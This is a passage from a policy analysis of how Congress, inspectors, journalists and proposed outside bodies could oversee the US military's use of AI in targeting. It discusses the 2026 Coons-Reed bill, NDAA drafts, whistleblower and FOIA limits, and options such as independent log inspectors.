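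A complaint about President Trump's July 2019 phone call with Ukraine's president tested this route. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, because the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the law did not cover it. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, and the administration released it under political pressure in late September. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, saying he had lost confidence in him.

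The channel worked, but only because Atkinson was willing to tell Congress about a complaint that his superior was withholding. The 2025 dismissals may make his successors more cautious. Hegseth's announced limits on anonymous complaints could also discourage complaints from people in small secret programmes, where a few details are enough to identify who complained.

The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about policy, which also makes complaints about AI harder to bring. An analyst who reports that officials falsified a model's test results has a clear case, but one who thinks a 10% error rate is too high for bombing may be told that this is a policy question. If only 12 members of Congress are allowed to know a programme's details, an analyst who contacts any other member about it could break the secrecy rules.

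An agency can also retaliate against an analyst by revoking the security clearance the analyst needs to work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have mostly followed that approach. Later rules let employees appeal to inspectors general if they believe they lost a clearance for speaking up.

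### What reporters can find out

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts properly classified ones. It also exempts companies' trade secrets and advice given within the government before a decision. These exemptions could cover a supplier's technical documents or a lawyer's doubts about a model. An agency may also refuse to say whether a record exists. People can challenge a refusal in court, though judges usually accept an agency's reasonable explanation of why a record is secret.

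The Secretary can also withhold unclassified information about defence "critical infrastructure" if its release would reveal serious weaknesses, but the written reasons must be available to the public on request. In 2019 The Intercept reported that the department had used this exemption to withhold every one of some 5,000 pages about Google's work on Project Maven. It is hard to believe that all of them would have revealed serious weaknesses.

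The department has also made it harder for reporters to meet officials. Under rules it introduced in autumn 2025, journalists could lose their Pentagon passes for seeking information the department had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. Officials said access to the building was a privilege and that leaks endangered troops. Nearly all major news organisations rejected the rules, and their reporters handed in their passes in October. The New York Times sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled key parts of the policy unconstitutional. It is unclear how much access reporters have regained.

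The loss of passes did not stop the leaks. Most of what the public knows about the school strike in Minab came from officials who spoke to reporters months after the walkout. The loss probably does more harm to routine contact, such as the chance to ask a mid-level official why a programme is late. Leaking is also risky, because people who disclose defence secrets can go to prison and the law provides no general exception for revealing wrongdoing. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a Washington Post reporter while investigating a contractor accused of illegally keeping classified documents.

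On 13 February, six weeks after the Maduro raid, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the department, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately answer its questions. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary in Small Wars Journal, adds that the mission reportedly included AI-enabled targeting that helped bomb several sites in Caracas.

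Court records from Anthropic's lawsuit later gave the story some support, because they covered the company's dispute with the department about the raid. Together, the leak and the lawsuit showed that the model was probably involved, but not what prompts it was given, what it produced or whether anyone checked the output before the bombing.

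## Which reforms are proposed, and what is said against them?

Many of the checks on military AI come from policies that the department or the president can withdraw. In 2026 lawmakers tried to turn some of these policies into law and extend them to software that recommends targets. Most proposals for new outside bodies to check compliance have come from scholars and advocates.

### The Coons-Reed bill

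On 8 June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence budget. Their bill would require the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The table lists its main clauses and two that the Armed Services Committee added two days later.

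| Clause | Weakness it addresses | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | The department can change the standard by itself | The Secretary |
| Senior review before prototyping and before fielding | Software that recommends targets needs no such review | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Realistic testing | Commercial models may arrive without it | The testing office |
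| Prohibited uses | A president can rescind bans that are not in a statute | The Secretary |
| Waiver of the updated legal review | None; it loosens an existing check | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Notice to Congress | Committees hear little about particular systems | The defence committees |
| Records of target selection (added by the committee) | Investigators may be unable to reconstruct a mistake | The department |
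| Incident repository (added by the committee) | One programme may not learn of another's failure | The department |

The bill keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out two levels to define it. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. These levels describe risk rather than judgment, and the bill does not specify what an officer must do differently with a Level 2 weapon, such as looking at each target before the weapon fires.

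For AI that is not a weapon, Level 2 covers systems that use protected personal or medical data and systems whose failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the mission. That definition leaves out harm to civilians, although preventing such harm is one stated purpose of sorting systems into levels. A model that ranked 200 sites and wrongly included one school might still count as performing its mission well. The only extra duty the bill attaches to Level 2 is a privacy assessment, which applies only to AI that is not a weapon, although a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) describes the levels as a way of scaling oversight to risk.

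The review clause would stop a Secretary from abolishing the two-stage senior review with a memo. But it would require fewer approvals than Directive 3000.09, under which three senior officials must approve at each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, would conduct both reviews. Before fielding, he would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff but would not need his consent. The bill would allow the department to keep its stricter procedure as well, but would not require it to.

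The review would cover weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability", a term that seems to include a language model that ranks targets. But the bill does not define the term, and one of its exceptions removes systems "that are not weapon systems". That exception appears in a list of exempt autonomous weapons, so it is probably best read as not affecting ordinary software, but a department lawyer who wanted to avoid the review could argue that it does.

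If the bill does cover ordinary software, Michael would have to issue an average of 126 approvals a year, or about one every two working days, because there are 378 use cases and each approval would last three years. Some would be for harmless tools, such as one that drafts travel forms. An approval would also cover any "substantially similar variant", and a supplier may release several versions of a model in three years. The bill lets the department decide whether a new version is similar enough.

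The testing clause is the most useful part of the bill because it applies however the department buys a system. A language model acquired under one of the May 2026 agreements would need realistic testing even though it never went through a weapons programme. The testing office would also have to make sure that later changes had not damaged the model's safety features. Some of the standards fit older machines better. One requires new tests when a system's "state transition matrix" changes, but a language model does not have this table of the modes a machine can be in and what moves it from one to another.

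The testing office's 46 staff would be responsible for 378 use cases, or about eight per person. The armed services could run most of the tests, but the office would still have to check them. The bill also does not make the decision to field a system depend on the tests, since Michael would not need the testing director's agreement.

Michael could also "temporarily" waive the updated legal review for a system the department was deploying in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The bill allows him to do so "for longer than one year" and sets no upper limit. The drafters may have meant "no longer than". As written, the clause is looser than the current directive, which requires the legal review even when the senior review is waived. The bill doesn't require him to notify Congress of the waiver.

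Congress would have more influence over weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative. He would have to notify the defence committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This veto may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, and the argument for letting a single committee do so is even weaker. In practice, departments often respect a committee's objection because the committee helps decide their budgets.

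### Three bans and an exception

The bill would bar the Secretary from letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A similar protection in Biden's framework almost certainly ended with Trump's June memorandum, but a statute would be much harder for a president to remove.

A second ban covers tracking or profiling people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That wording seems to apply to an analyst who builds a profile of protest organisers from purchased phone locations. However, the ban excludes activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The department already considers its purchases lawful, so the exception could permit the profiling that the ban appears to prohibit. Liang notes that the committee's version, which is based on this bill, has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than rival Democratic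 proposals.

The ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons applies only where there is no "appropriate" human judgment, so it depends on the same unclear phrase.

The bill provides no penalty for breaking these bans, and no right for an injured person to sue. Congress would receive an annual report until 2037 on "the administration of this section", but the report would not have to list the department's approvals, waivers or errors.

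### What the Senate committee added

The Armed Services Committee put most of the bill's language into its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted the language as part of the draft's base text. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Because the vote covered the whole draft, the majority's decision to include the AI rules is better evidence of support for them than the vote is.

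The committee also borrowed from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June. The committee's draft would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

After a strike like the one in Minab, such records could let investigators check which image the software had used and how old it was, without relying on officers' memories. The "logic" would be harder to record because a language model's explanations of itself are unreliable. Saving the model's exact version and all its inputs would be more informative.

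The incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Civil aviation has had something similar since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names, and pilots who report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. An analyst who saw a model misidentify a clinic as a depot would have less reason to report it if the repository belonged to her commander and recorded her name. The published descriptions of the committee's draft do not mention protection for people who report incidents.

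Other parts of the draft address the people who supervise AI. A Senate Armed Services Committee summary lists an assessment of whether using AI erodes essential military skills. An officer who has never built a target list by hand may struggle to check one produced by AI. GAO would study the department's whistleblower protections and its use of nondisclosure agreements. The draft would also set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed".

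### The House's version and the December text

The House Armed Services Committee based its proposal on the directive. It wanted the department to write or revise rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The proposal names target development and "weaponeering" (choosing the weapon for a target). The wording quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine applies more clearly than the Coons-Reed bill to a language model that ranks targets.

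But the department would write those rules itself. It could require realistic tests and a senior official's approval, or only ask commanders to use AI responsibly. The same part of the House Armed Services Committee's draft also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, so officials would be working on faster deployment and tighter rules at the same time.

Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for planning and targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also worried about whether restrictions could be loosened quickly enough as the technology improves. His concern is a good reason for a statute to require testing but leave the methods to rules that officials can update.

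The Senate's draft stalled on 14 July, when senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking it up, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate committee published a negotiated text that draws on both versions (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

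Their announcement did not list which AI provisions the negotiators had kept, so the clauses from June may not be in the final bill. The negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. It also has a section on a "test and evaluation repository" which, judging by its title, concerns test results and not failures in use.

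As of 8 December, both chambers still had to pass the text and the president still had to sign it. Bills expire if they do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Coons and Reed would have to reintroduce any part of their own bill that the defence act leaves out.

In October a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill on the commercial models that the department already uses. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would order the Secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Two weeks later, Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for "robust guardrails" in the defence act.

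### Would more review help China?

American troops could die if paperwork in Washington delays an AI system and China fields a better one first. In their summary, Coons and Reed warn that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace, but they argue that human oversight is "not a brake on adoption" and that it makes confident adoption possible.

Review can help the military, since troops may ignore a tool they don't trust, and a fault that testers miss may force the department to withdraw a system in the middle of a war. But review also takes time, and it would delay some good systems. A month's wait for a program that detects incoming drones could lead to more deaths than the program's errors would. The department does not appear to have published how long its present reviews take, so neither side can show how much time a new law would add.

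A law could limit the delay by matching the review to each system's risk. Software that drafts travel forms could go into use after a basic security check, while a model that ranks targets would need tests on secret cases with known answers. The Coons-Reed bill sorts systems into two risk levels but requires the same two reviews for both. Exempting Level 1 and giving reviewers a deadline for Level 2 would address much of the objection about delay.

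Commanders would also need an emergency procedure. A short waiver, with immediate notice to Congress and a fixed end date, would let them use a promising system while testing continued. The bill's open-ended waiver lets the department field systems quickly but gives it little reason to finish the legal review.

### A board that the department cannot dismiss

Under all of these bills, department officials would do most of the enforcing. Some reformers therefore want an outside body with security clearances. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended strengthening the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board so it could examine AI in counterterrorism. In 2024 Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, proposed an independent body, modeled on the board, to oversee AI in national security more widely. Deeks proposes a joint congressional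 committee with permanent expert staff, which would put similar expertise in Congress.

One objection to a new board is that there are already too many reviewers. The department has an inspector general and a testing office, GAO audits it, and the Institute for Law & AI describes how the fiscal 2026 act added a steering committee and a model assessment framework. A new board could ask the same officials for the same documents. But none of the existing reviewers has published error rates for the language models on classified networks. A board that focused on measuring errors would duplicate little of their work, though Congress might get the same result faster by giving GAO more engineers and ordering it to measure them.

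The president's powers as commander in chief are a harder problem. The Constitution lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules for their "Government and Regulation", so Congress can set testing standards for equipment with little legal risk. A law that let a board stop a particular air strike would be much easier to challenge. Presidents have resisted even general rules. When Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005, President George W. Bush signed the law but wrote that he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief.

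Supreme Court rulings also make it difficult to give a board both independence and power. After the Court's June 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, a president could probably dismiss the members of a board that gave orders to the department. Congress could put the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, where the president could not dismiss its members. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. A board in the legislative branch could therefore inspect a targeting model and report that it was unsafe, but could not order the department to switch it off.

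That would still be a real improvement if Congress used its control of spending to act on the reports.

### Protecting testers and lawyers

Congress could also make existing supervisors harder to remove. One precedent is the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear reactors, who normally serves for eight years, longer than most Secretaries, and is responsible for reactor safety throughout the fleet. A chief AI tester with a similar term would have less reason to please any one Secretary. The comparison is limited because a language model can change within weeks, while a reactor design changes over decades.

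A fixed term would not stop a determined president from dismissing the tester. The dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 suggests that requiring notice would not either, though notice makes a dismissal harder to hide. The committee's draft, which Bill Sponsor reproduces as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section on telling Congress when certain generals and admirals leave early or lose their posts. If that section covers judge advocates general, Congress would at least learn officially of a dismissal like those of February 2025. Another section would change whistleblower protections.

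Junior staff may need protection more than their chiefs do, because the engineer who runs a test sees the result before anyone has made it sound better. A law could require the department to send that result to the testing office and GAO at the same time as to the programme's manager, who could then dispute it but not withhold it.

### An inventory that Congress can see

Patel's proposal to publish summaries of agencies' AI inventories would help the public, but a supervisor needs the classified inventory. It could list each system's purpose, its model version, the date and result of its last test, and the person responsible for it. GAO or cleared committee staff could then ask why a model had gone a year without a test, or find every programme affected by a fault in one version.

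Security officers have good reason to object that such an inventory would be a valuable target for spies. A list of every secret AI programme could reveal what the department can do and where it is weak. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which had kept the records together.

The inventory could leave out mission names and the places where the department uses a model. For the most secret programmes, it might hold only a code number, a model version and a contact, which would be enough to send a warning. GAO's staff have already reviewed a list of more than 200 secret AI activities. The department has also given some AI suppliers' engineers access to classified networks, so it would be hard to argue that a few more cleared auditors are an unacceptable risk.

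### What overseers in other countries may see

Malik and colleagues' comparison of six democracies, published in October 2026, gives little reason to think that other parliaments supervise military AI better, because the British and Australian committees are allowed to see little of current operations. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must also remove material from its public reports if the prime minister considers it harmful to the agencies' work, though it must disclose that something has been removed. The committee sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020.

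Some expert bodies abroad have stronger powers than these committees. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a legal right to see almost any government information, including the armed forces' intelligence files, but not cabinet secrets. It publishes reports after consulting the government about what must stay secret.

The CTIVD, the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, comes closest to having what a technical inspector would need. It supervises military as well as civilian intelligence, and its staff can search the services' computer systems directly, so officials don't choose what it sees. It publishes its findings and puts secret details in annexes for members of parliament. Since 2024, a temporary law has also allowed it to stop some operations, though ministers can appeal.

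The Dutch example weakens the claim that giving outsiders direct access to secret systems would cripple the services. But the Netherlands has far fewer operations to supervise, and its committee oversees intelligence, not air strikes.

### Inspectors with access to the logs

Even a well-written law would leave the department in control of most of the facts. The department could certify that officers had exercised appropriate judgment, or that a model had passed its tests, and Congress would have no easy way to check. More reporting requirements would not solve this, because the department writes the reports.

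The best reform would be to let inspectors search the logs themselves. GAO or a new board could station a few engineers at the offices that run the largest systems, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at nuclear power plants. The engineers could draw a random sample of a model's recommendations, check each one against later intelligence and send the error rate to the defence committees. Wei and Shu propose government-owned software that keeps the logs for every supplier's model, which would make this easier because inspectors would not have to learn a different system for each company.

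To protect operations, the inspectors could work only on the department's own computers and examine strikes only after they end. The Secretary might still refuse them access to some programmes. A law could require him to report each refusal to the defence committees within days, and could cut off funding for the system if it went a year without an inspection.

Staff could also avoid the logs. Hegseth sent details of the Yemen strikes from his personal phone, and an officer might likewise copy a model's target list into a message and then delete the message. Congress could reduce that risk by barring commanders from using a model's recommendation in a strike unless the log contains it.
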